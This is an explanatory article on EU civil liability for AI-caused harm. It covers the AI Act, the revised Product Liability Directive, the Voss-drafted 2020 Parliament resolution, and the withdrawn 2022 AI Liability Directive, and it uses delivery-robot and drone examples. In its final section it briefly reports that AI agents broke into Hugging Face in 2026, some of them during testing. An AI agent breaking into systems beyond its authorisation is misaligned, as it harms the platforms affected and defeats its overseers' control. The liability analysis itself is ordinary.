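# Kai Zenner and Axel Voss on civil liability rules for AI in the European Union

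## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, and who are Voss and Zenner?

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, enforced by a claim in court. In the European Union, the 27 member states set most of the rules, but EU law covers defective products. Since about 2020, politicians and lawyers have argued over whether harm from artificial intelligence needs separate EU rules. Axel Voss, a German centre-right Member of the European Parliament, and Kai Zenner, who heads his office, have both called for such rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive (AILD) in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

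Suppose a supermarket's grocery delivery robot turns across a pavement, knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. The supermarket runs the robot, a second company built it, and a third wrote the navigation software, which received an update over the network the week before. The pedestrian has no contract with any of them.

Her ordinary route to compensation is fault-based liability, under which a defendant has to pay only if it intentionally or negligently breached a duty of care. She bears the burden of proof, so she must prove the breach, the damage, and a causal link between the two, and she loses on any disputed point that stays unproved. She can easily prove the damage with an X-ray and her pay slips. The breach and the causal link are much harder to prove, and the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) attributes this to the complexity,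 autonomy and opacity of AI.

Opacity means that nobody can easily see why the system did what it did. An expert witness can read conventional software and look for the faulty instruction, but a trained model's behaviour comes from a great many numerical values set during training, and usually no one can identify the ones that made the robot turn. The defendant holds whatever evidence exists. Zenner writes in an article for the think tank CEPA that victims cannot see logs, model documentation, choices about training data, or system updates.

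Autonomy causes a different problem. No person steered the robot into the pedestrian, and an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue the robot. The pedestrian has to show that an earlier human act, such as a skipped test or a badly chosen set of training data, led the robot to turn as it did that evening. Recital 3 of the 2022 proposal, which EUmonitor reproduces, describes this as excessively difficult, if not impossible, for certain AI systems. HLC's *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules* notes that if a system goes on learning after its sale, it also becomes harder to tell a human mistake from a defect in the machine.

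The law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists data providers, developers of the underlying model, application developers, integrators and deployers as typical members of an AI supply chain. Each can blame another, and to win a fault claim against any of them, the victim must prove that member's own breach.

Such a claim can still succeed. Courts can already help a claimant when the defendant holds the decisive information, and Clyde & Co report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British expert group, concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI. The European Commission had a narrower concern in 2022. It expected judges in different national systems to improvise, leaving companies unable to predict or insure their liability, and it expected high up-front costs to deter some victims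 from suing.

A legislature can help the pedestrian by changing what she must prove. The bolder option is strict liability, which makes the defendant liable for harm whether or not it was at fault. Manufacturers have long been strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, such as a kettle that burns its owner because of a defect. A milder option keeps the conditions of liability but makes them easier to prove through a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court takes a fact as true unless the other side disproves it. The claimant normally has to establish something first, for instance that the defendant broke a safety rule. A presumption is therefore weaker than a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would require the defendant to clear itself from the outset.

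Two EU laws bear most directly on the robot case. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), as a directive, must first be written into each country's national law, which can be slow. The deadline was 9 December 2026, and on 4 December the Austrian blogger and software maker Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill.

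### The AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety and transparency duties for AI according to risk. Most of them fall on providers, the firms that develop an AI system and put it on the market, and some on deployers, the firms or bodies that use it. The overview on the European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.
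- **High risk.** This level covers software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and also AI safety components in products, for example in robot-assisted surgery. Providers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.
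- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here and face few specific duties or none.

The high-risk duties, which matter most for physical injury, do not apply yet. Most were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force a few days earlier and postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III of the Act), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The reason given in recital 40 is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

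A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amendment applies this exemption to the type and model, so a company may keep selling new units of an old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

If the delivery robot counts as machinery, which seems likely, most of the Act does not apply to it directly under the amendment. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate regulation on machinery, and those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

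Even if the AI Act fully applied, it would not compensate the pedestrian for the wrist injury. Its sanctions fall under public law, and the fines that the Commission's AI Office imposes go into the EU budget.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers compensation, making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The EU adopted the first version in 1985. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

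Only natural persons can claim compensation, though their heirs, their insurers or an organisation acting for them may bring the claim. The victim need not have bought the product, so a passer-by qualifies. She can recover for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for work, data used for work and the defective product itself are excluded. Her medical bills, lost wages and smashed private phone would therefore qualify. Whether she also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

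She can sue the manufacturer of the robot and the maker of a defective component, such as the navigation software. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name any of these, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same applies to some online marketplaces. If several companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, which means she can claim the whole sum from any of them and they settle their shares among themselves. No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the victim. She cannot sue the supermarket under these rules if it merely runs the robot and has not substantially modified it, so any claim against it must rely on national law.

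Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but she must still prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. Two sets of evidence rules in the European Union's directive are meant to help the injured person prove her case.

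Under Article 9, if the claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible and requests disclosure, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the evidence to be presented in a form a layperson understands, which could matter a good deal when the evidence is a robot's log file.

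Article 10 adds rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. A robot that drives into someone standing still in daylight would probably meet the last condition. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. How much this helps claimants will depend on what judges accept as "excessive" and "likely", and there are no judgments yet.

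The manufacturer escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence might help the maker of a poorly understood AI model, though member states may exclude it, within limits. The manufacturer can normally also plead that the defect probably arose only after the sale, but not if the cause was software, a bad update or a missing safety update within its control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so the robot's maker could not use this defence if last week's update caused the defect. The pedestrian has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Her right normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

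The new rules cover products that come onto the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive continues only for products from before that day, so neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December", and the correction appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026. If the supermarket's robot was on the market before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive still governs the pedestrian's claim.

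### The two men and the legislature they work in

The Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where member state governments sit, then negotiate the text and must both agree to it. Parliament's research service describes the two as acting "on equal footing" (EPRS, 2023).

Axel Voss, born in 1963, is a lawyer and a member of Germany's Christian Democrats (CDU) who has sat in the European Parliament since 2009. According to b-future's *Axel Voss*, a speaker profile, he coordinates the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) in the Committee on Legal Affairs and is a substitute on the civil liberties and internal market committees. The profile also lists him as his group's rapporteur for the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. A rapporteur drafts a position on a file and leads the work on it, while a shadow rapporteur follows the file for a political group.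 APEL's *Axel Voss* records that he was rapporteur of Parliament's special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022 and a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page shows that he wrote the resolution on liability that Parliament adopted in 2020 and was rapporteur for the Commission's 2022 proposal.

Kai Zenner, who studied politics and law, has been Voss's head of office and digital policy adviser since 2017. He negotiated the AI Act at the technical level, where staff prepare compromises for members to settle. Table.Media's *Kai Zenner the AI influencer* describes how he became known for reporting on those talks on LinkedIn, X and his blog. His September 2025 slide presentation, *Europäische Souveränität*, lists the AI Liability Directive among his key files. His CEPA article calls for new EU-wide liability rules alongside the AI Act and carries a note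 that the views are his own, not those of Parliament or the EPP group.

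## What did Parliament ask for in 2020, and what did the Commission propose in 2022?

In 2020 Voss tried to make it easier for people like the injured pedestrian to claim against the business that runs an AI system. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission to propose a law. Voss drafted such a request, dated 4 May 2020, and included the full text of a proposed regulation (European Parliament, *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, 2020).

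### Voss's draft of May 2020

Voss thought that existing liability law mostly worked. His explanatory statement said that product liability law should cover producers, and national fault rules should cover hackers and other outsiders. He wanted new rules only for the "deployer", the person who decides on the use of an AI system, controls the risk and benefits from its operation. People hurt by an AI system in a public place usually have no contract with its deployer, and Voss expected many of their claims to fail because they could not prove fault.

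He proposed strict liability for high-risk systems. He compared the deployer to the owner of a car or a pet, who also controls something that can endanger the public unpredictably. The deployer could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control, would excuse it.

The Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, so Parliament used its own definition of "high-risk". An annex listed five kinds of system: drones, vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. The annex tied the robots to a sector called "assistance", so it is unclear whether a grocery robot would have qualified. The Commission was to review the list every six months and could change it unless Parliament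 or the Council objected.

For all other systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the court would presume that the deployer was at fault. The deployer could avoid liability by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. Alternatively, it could show that someone had activated the system without its knowledge, despite reasonable precautions. The victim would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but not which human mistake caused the system's behaviour.

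Deployers of listed systems had to carry liability insurance. Voss rejected a publicly funded compensation scheme and trusted insurers to develop the necessary policies. He also left out immaterial harm, such as injury to dignity from discrimination, because he thought anti-discrimination, consumer and data protection law dealt with it better.

### What Parliament changed

Parliament adopted a revised text, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The text kept Voss's two tiers, strict liability for listed systems and presumed fault for the rest, but changed who would pay damages and for what harm.

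The biggest change concerned companies that continuously support an AI system. Voss had grouped them with the system's producer, outside his new rules. Parliament replaced "deployer" with "operator" and split operators into two types. The frontend operator has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's operation, like the supermarket with its robot. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. Parliament's reason, given in Recital 10, was that the more autonomous a system is, the more its behaviour depends on whoever updates it, and the backend operator may have more control than the business using it. The new rules would cover backend operators unless the Product Liability Directive already did.

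Both kinds of operator needed insurance for listed systems, and both were jointly and severally liable. Voss's draft had divided liability equally among deployers unless there was another basis for setting their shares. Parliament instead based each operator's share on its degree of control over the risk.

Parliament also added significant immaterial harm, but only where it led to a verifiable economic loss. A rejected job applicant might therefore have had a claim if they could prove lost income, but not for humiliation alone. Parliament gave victims better access to information by requiring the producer to cooperate with them. Voss's draft had required the producer to cooperate only with the deployer, to help it prove its innocence.

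Parliament was less confident than Voss about insurance. It warned that leaving compulsory cover entirely to the market would probably produce uniform policies with disproportionately high premiums, and it asked the Commission to work with insurers. It still opposed a taxpayer-funded EU compensation fund.

Parliament kept the rule that an annex must list every high-risk system but deleted Voss's five entries, leaving the annex empty. Strict liability would therefore have applied to no system until the Commission added entries. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, Parliament called for strict liability for systems not yet assessed if they caused repeated serious incidents, but the articles of the requested regulation contain no such rule.

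A later scholarly proposal suggests a weakness in using one high-risk category. It would reserve strict liability for systems that should not harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles, and apply only rebuttable presumptions to systems that unavoidably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring. A lender has to refuse some applicants even if its software works perfectly. If the Commission had listed credit scoring as high-risk under Parliament's text, a lender might have owed compensation for a justified refusal that caused a provable loss. The text's definition of high risk reduces this danger by requiring potential harm that is random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. But once a system was listed, Article 4 made its operator liable for "any harm or damage" it caused.

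### Three injured people and one drone

Suppose a parcel drone crashes in a busy square and injures three people. Their medical costs and lost earnings amount to EUR 1.5 million, EUR 1 million and EUR 0.5 million.

Voss's annex listed drones, so the delivery company would have been strictly liable. His draft capped compensation at EUR 10 million for all deaths and injuries from one accident and at EUR 2 million for all property damage. The three claims add up to EUR 3 million, and the company would have had to pay them in full.

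Under the adopted text, the company would have been strictly liable only if the Commission had put drones on the list. Parliament reduced the caps to EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage or immaterial harm, but it's unclear whether the EUR 2 million was for each person or for the whole accident. Article 5(1) refers to harm to "an affected person", and according to recital 16 the ceiling is low because it concerns a single person. But Article 5(2) requires a proportional cut whenever the combined compensation for several victims exceeds the maximum. If the cap covers the whole accident, only EUR 2 million is available for claims of EUR 3 million, so each person gets two thirds of their claim.

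| Claim (EUR) | Voss's draft | Adopted text, one cap per accident | Adopted text, one cap per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 666,667 | 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 333,333 | 500,000 |

The inconsistency probably arose in the editing. In Voss's draft, Article 5(1) set a total for "one or several persons", and Article 5(2) explained how to divide it. Parliament rewrote the first paragraph and kept the second word for word. Article 5(2) has no function if every victim has a separate cap, which favours the two-thirds result, but Parliament may simply have forgotten to delete it. With separate caps, the adopted text could even have been more generous than the draft: twelve people with claims of EUR 1 million each would have received EUR 12 million instead of sharing EUR 10 million. (Article 6(2) in both versions also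 refers to the lower property cap when it deals with injuries, apparently by mistake.)

If the Commission had left drones off the list, the court would have presumed the company's fault, and national law would have set the compensation, without the European caps. Victims of an unlisted drone might therefore have recovered more than victims of a listed one, unless the company could prove it had been careful.

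Now suppose the company has paid EUR 2 million, and a software firm that supports the fleet had three quarters of the control over the risk. The firm does not count as a producer under the Product Liability Directive. Under the adopted text, the company could recover EUR 1.5 million from the firm. Under Voss's draft, the firm was not a deployer and owed no share as one, so the company would have had to pursue it under the rules for producers.

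### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 was much narrower. It applied to fault-based claims outside contract and changed only how claimants could obtain evidence and prove their case. National law would still have determined what counted as fault, which kinds of damage deserved compensation and how much victims received. Companies as well as individuals could claim, and the defendant could be anyone at fault, not just an operator. Member states could keep rules that were better for victims, including strict liability.

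The proposal did not cover cases where an AI system only advised a person who then caused the harm. If a doctor follows a system's mistaken suggestion, the victim can trace the injury to the doctor's decision, so the European Commission saw no special difficulty in proving such claims.

Under Article 3, a court could order a provider or user (in the final AI Act, a deployer) to disclose evidence about a specific high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. An injured person could request this even before suing, if she had first asked the provider or user and it had refused. She had to show that her claim was plausible, and the court had to limit disclosure, much as under Article 9 of the revised Product Liability Directive. During a lawsuit, the court could also order disclosure from a provider or user that was not the defendant, but only after the claimant had made all proportionate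 attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.

If a defendant disobeyed such an order during the lawsuit, the court would presume that it had committed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. The presumption did not apply to a company that had only refused the injured person's first request, before any court was involved.

Article 4 dealt with causation. When an AI system injures someone, the causal chain has two links: a human fault influences what the system does (its "output"), and the output causes the injury. The second link is often visible, as when a drone hits a person. The first lies inside the system, and the court would presume it under three conditions:

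- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be the breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, caused the damage.

A company might well meet these conditions if it let a system operate outside its permitted area and the system injured someone there, but not if it forgot to file documents with an authority and someone was later injured.

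Article 4 was harder to use against providers of high-risk systems. The claimant had to prove that the provider had breached an AI Act duty on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. Against a professional user, the claimant only had to prove that the user had ignored the instructions or had fed the system irrelevant data that was under the user's control.

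For a high-risk system, the presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to document their systems and disclose the records. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. It applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. Any defendant could rebut the presumption.

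Suppose the delivery company had permission to fly its drone only along the river but sent it across the square. The Commission's explanatory memorandum cites EU drone rules as an example of duties whose breach can count as fault. The three victims would have to prove that the company left the permitted route, that the route restriction was meant to protect people on the ground, and that the drone's descent injured them. The court could then presume that the breach led to the descent if it found that link reasonably likely. If the system was not high-risk, the court would also have to find the link excessively difficult to prove. The company might reply that the same navigation error would have occurred over the river. If it failed to prove this, the victims could recover whatever national law allowed, without a European cap.

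If the drone had kept to its route with every update installed but misjudged the square, the victims might have no breach to prove, and Article 4 would then not help them. Voss's draft would still have made the company pay, because drones were on his list. Even for an unlisted system, both of Parliament's texts would have required the company to prove its diligence, so the company would have lost if the evidence was inconclusive.

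It's doubtful whether the victims could have used Article 3. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used a delivery drone to illustrate how the directive would help people obtain evidence. But the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) said the AI Act's requirements did not cover autonomous drones, and the explanatory memorandum ruled out disclosure requests to parties that had no obligations under that Act. National rules might still have given the victims access to the flight records, and in some countries strict liability for aircraft might have made those records less important.

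Article 5 of the proposed directive postponed the decision on whether operators of certain AI systems should face strict liability and whether insurance was necessary. Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the Commission would then have had up to five more years to report on both questions. A proposal for strict liability could therefore have come about seven years after the directive entered into force.

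The scholarly proposal to distinguish between kinds of harm also implies a criticism of the Commission's approach. The proposal would combine strict liability for certain high-risk systems with presumptions of defectiveness, fault and causality in other cases. The Commission's text mainly presumed causality, and presumed fault only when a defendant defied a disclosure order. A victim who could not identify a breach would therefore fail before the presumption of causality could help her. Zenner also considered the directive too cautious.

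### Why the Commission did not follow Parliament

The Commission shared Parliament's stated aim of giving victims of AI the same protection as other victims, but disagreed about how much help this required. In its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), the Commission's internal quality-control body asked why the options did not include a complete reversal of the burden of proof. The Commission gave several reasons in the final impact assessment.

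A rebuttable presumption interferes less with national civil law than a reversal of the burden of proof, and the European Commission doubted that member states would accept more interference. It also argued that a reversal would systematically favour victims of AI over people injured by other technologies and might discourage companies from using AI. This objection is reasonable for simple systems whose mistakes are easy to trace, but weaker for opaque systems, where a reversal might only make up for the victim's lack of information.

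The Commission also cited opposition from business. In its public consultation, 54 of 86 business respondents opposed shifting the burden of proof and 21 supported it. The same number, 54, opposed letting courts draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose information, but the Commission proposed that anyway. The same impact assessment rejected the idea that potential defendants' interest in keeping compensation gaps should determine public policy. Business opposition can therefore explain only part of the decision.

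The Commission mainly argued that it was too early for strict liability, because the products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available and insurers lacked data on claims. Some governments were also cautious, and two had opposed harmonised strict liability in the consultation. The Commission accepted that strict liability could suit autonomous drones and vehicles, since they can seriously harm people who never chose to be near them. EU law already required insurance for drones above 20 kg.

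Other evidence in the impact assessment favoured acting sooner. Of the 88 EU citizens who answered the question, 68 supported fully harmonised strict liability. In an economic study for the Commission, the consultancy Deloitte concluded that the best options combined easier proof with strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a special risk profile. It expected greater legal certainty and predictable insurance premiums to outweigh the initial costs for operators. But Deloitte had few survey responses and little quantitative data, so it could not show how large these benefits would be.

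The Commission rejected special rules on immaterial harm because national traditions differ and the problem is not specific to AI. If only victims of AI could claim for such harm, a job applicant who faced discrimination from a human recruiter might have a weaker claim than one who faced it from an algorithm. The Commission also chose a directive over the regulation Parliament preferred, because it expected governments to resist rules they could not fit into their own civil law.

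## Why was the directive withdrawn, and could it return?

On 11 February 2025, the Commission put the AI Liability Directive on a list of proposals it planned to withdraw. Voss had opened a public consultation on the directive eight days earlier.

### A long pause and a short restart

Parliament and the Council had done little work on the proposal until then. *AI Liability* (2025), an article by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes a tacit agreement between them to settle the AI Act first, so that the two laws would match. In July 2024, with the AI Act agreed, the Commission sent them an updated proposal that followed the Act's wording. Sasdelli writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that the update also gave more responsibility to companies that use AI systems.

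By then the need for the directive was less obvious, because the revised PLD was going to cover software. Sasdelli reports that in July 2024 Voss was worried about overlaps between the two directives, but saw enough "loopholes" in the product rules to carry on with the AI directive. At about the same time, Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* described both Parliament and the Council as sceptical.

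Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the file, asked Parliament's research service for a second impact assessment. The research service published it on 19 September 2024 and, as Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* notes, criticised the Commission for analysing the policy options too thinly. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, one of the research service's main recommendations was to extend the directive to general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT), other "high-impact" systems, and software. It also recommended that the EU consider mixing fault-based and strict liability, and that it replace the directive with a regulation on liability for software in general.

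The last recommendation, a law covering all software, would avoid disputes about what counts as AI. If the grocery robot followed navigation rules that a programmer had written by hand, the pedestrian might find it just as hard to prove what went wrong, but the 2022 proposal would have helped her only if the software met the AI Act's definition of an AI system. A law on all software would affect many more companies and change more national law, though, so it would probably meet more opposition.

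Voss published a timetable on 21 January 2025. He planned to present a draft report on 4 June and hold the final vote in Parliament in February 2026. Freeman, a lawyer at Covington, records that Voss's six-week consultation began on 3 February. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, also wanted to continue work on the directive. Stieffatre reports that the work had stalled for a time while Hungary held the chair.

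Voss was open to dropping the directive before it was withdrawn. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that he suggested combining the 27 national liability laws during a committee debate. He added that if Parliament could not create added value for businesses, consumers or member states, "we will consider dropping it".

### How Voss and Zenner reacted

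Voss was much less relaxed once the Commission had decided to withdraw the directive. Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that he called the decision a "strategic mistake". On LinkedIn, he accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", as quoted by Coulter (2025) in *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*. He also predicted that a patchwork of 27 national systems would suffocate European start-ups.

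That prediction is questionable because the 2022 text would have left most of the patchwork in place. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone points out in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that companies would still have needed experts on each country's law. She concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubted that the differences between national systems usually change the outcome much. Voss's warning supports a wider regulation better than it supports the directive he was defending.

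In April 2025 he wrote a letter with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who followed the file for his group. They warned of legal fragmentation and weaker protection for injured people, according to the summary in MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025).

Two weeks after the announcement, Zenner argued in a commentary for the think tank CEPS (2025) that liability rules hold the makers and users of harmful technology to account without loading AI companies with red tape. In June he told the law firm Simmons & Simmons that he hoped the Commission could still rethink its position, though he was not very optimistic. Mason Hayes & Curran report that at a conference in Dublin he was confident that legislative procedure allowed a revival, but less confident given the political climate and the Commission's lack of appetite. He doesn't seem to have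 put a number on the chances.

### Four explanations for the withdrawal

The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". There is good evidence that many governments disliked the proposal. Freeman describes strong opposition from a coalition of countries in the Council. Mason Hayes & Curran write that France led the coalition, which questioned the need for the directive and found it too complex. Sasdelli writes that diplomats had shown little interest even before that.

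It's harder to show that agreement was impossible. The Commission may well have been right that talks would fail, but it withdrew the directive before Parliament and the Council had begun to negotiate. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Parliament did not yet have a draft report. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the list, said that the withdrawn proposals in general were sometimes stuck for many years, but this one had stalled largely because Parliament and the Council were waiting for the AI Act.

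The second explanation is the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, made this case to the Legal Affairs Committee in spring 2025. Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* reports her saying that the EU should simplify its existing digital rules and fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) adds that the directive was put on the withdrawal list "at the eleventh hour", after pressure from Virkkunen. If that is right, simplification explains why the Commission acted in February instead of letting Voss finish his draft, which the Council's resistance does not explain.

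Virkkunen also said she preferred regulations, arguing that the directive would not have produced uniform rules because member states implement directives in different ways. The 2022 text supports her argument, since it let countries keep rules more generous to victims. Frattone adds that courts might have interpreted vague conditions such as "excessive difficulty" differently. But the risk of uneven rules is a reason to propose a regulation, which the Commission did not do in 2022 or afterwards. The revised PLD, on which the Commission now relies, is also a directive.

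The third explanation is American pressure. US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European tech regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, held on 10 and 11 February, and the Commission adopted its work programme on the 11th. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reports that the Commission added the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of the programme.

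This connection rests on timing. Virkkunen's intervention would explain a late addition just as well, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised at the same summit to cut red tape. Sasdelli reports that Ioana Mazilescu, a Commission official, told Parliament's Internal Market Committee on 18 February that the main reason was the difficulty of the file itself. Governments and members of Parliament had been sceptical since at least the summer of 2024, before Vance became vice president. Frattone thinks that American opposition may have influenced the decision but that the directive's prospects were already poor. Vance's speech could have affected when the Commission withdrew the directive, but the Commission would probably have withdrawn it anyway.

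Voss told the IAPP that the explanation for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists". Industry opposed the directive, and the tech association CCIA welcomed its withdrawal. This doesn't establish that lobbying changed the Commission's mind, and Voss's "likely" shows that he was inferring it. Several governments and leading members of his own group, the EPP, had their own objections.

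The fourth explanation is opposition inside Parliament. The Internal Market Committee, which advised the Legal Affairs Committee on the file, called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection. It argued that the proposal lacked evidence and could harm innovation and competitiveness, according to Werner (2025) in *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. But the committee adopted this opinion only on 20 May 2025, by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*), so the vote cannot have caused the announcement made in February.

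An earlier draft by the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski might have contributed to the withdrawal. Kroet reports that he published it in January, so the Commission could have known what to expect. But Sasdelli dates the publication of a committee opinion to 24 February. If that was the same draft, it also came after the announcement.

The Internal Market Committee's vote in May probably mattered more for what happened next. Šefčovič had described the list as an invitation to debate and said the Commission might keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council promised to do extensive work on it. After the vote, Voss could hardly claim that Parliament was united behind him, since the EPP was among the groups that had opposed the directive in the committee.

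### The end of the 2022 text

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could still have asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. Frattone had predicted that the Court would probably uphold such a decision unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend not suing. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) list Voss as present but give only the vote totals, so his position is unknown.

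The committee was less content with the withdrawal than the vote suggests. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that solid centre-right opposition to the challenge was decisive, but that progressive members also held back to avoid harming another lawsuit. An earlier article, *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* (Bertuzzi, 2025), compared the planned challenge to a similar one over a withdrawn bill on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet an industry standard. Some of the 20 may therefore have voted against suing for tactical reasons even though they disliked the withdrawal.

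### The dispute of autumn 2026

Debate about liability resumed because of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents, some of them during testing, led to a new argument about who should pay for the harm. The Commission began looking into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

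The Turkish news site Haberler reported on 25 September, in *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026), that Voss found the Commission's response to AI safety risks too slow and its enforcement of the AI Act inadequate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Voss was among several members who saw gaps in the law after the incidents.

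On 22 October 2026 Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg and spent much of the debate on the withdrawn directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

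The old text would have met her demand only in part. Companies such as Hugging Face could have relied on it, as they can't on the revised PLD. But its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent still being tested probably wouldn't have counted as one.

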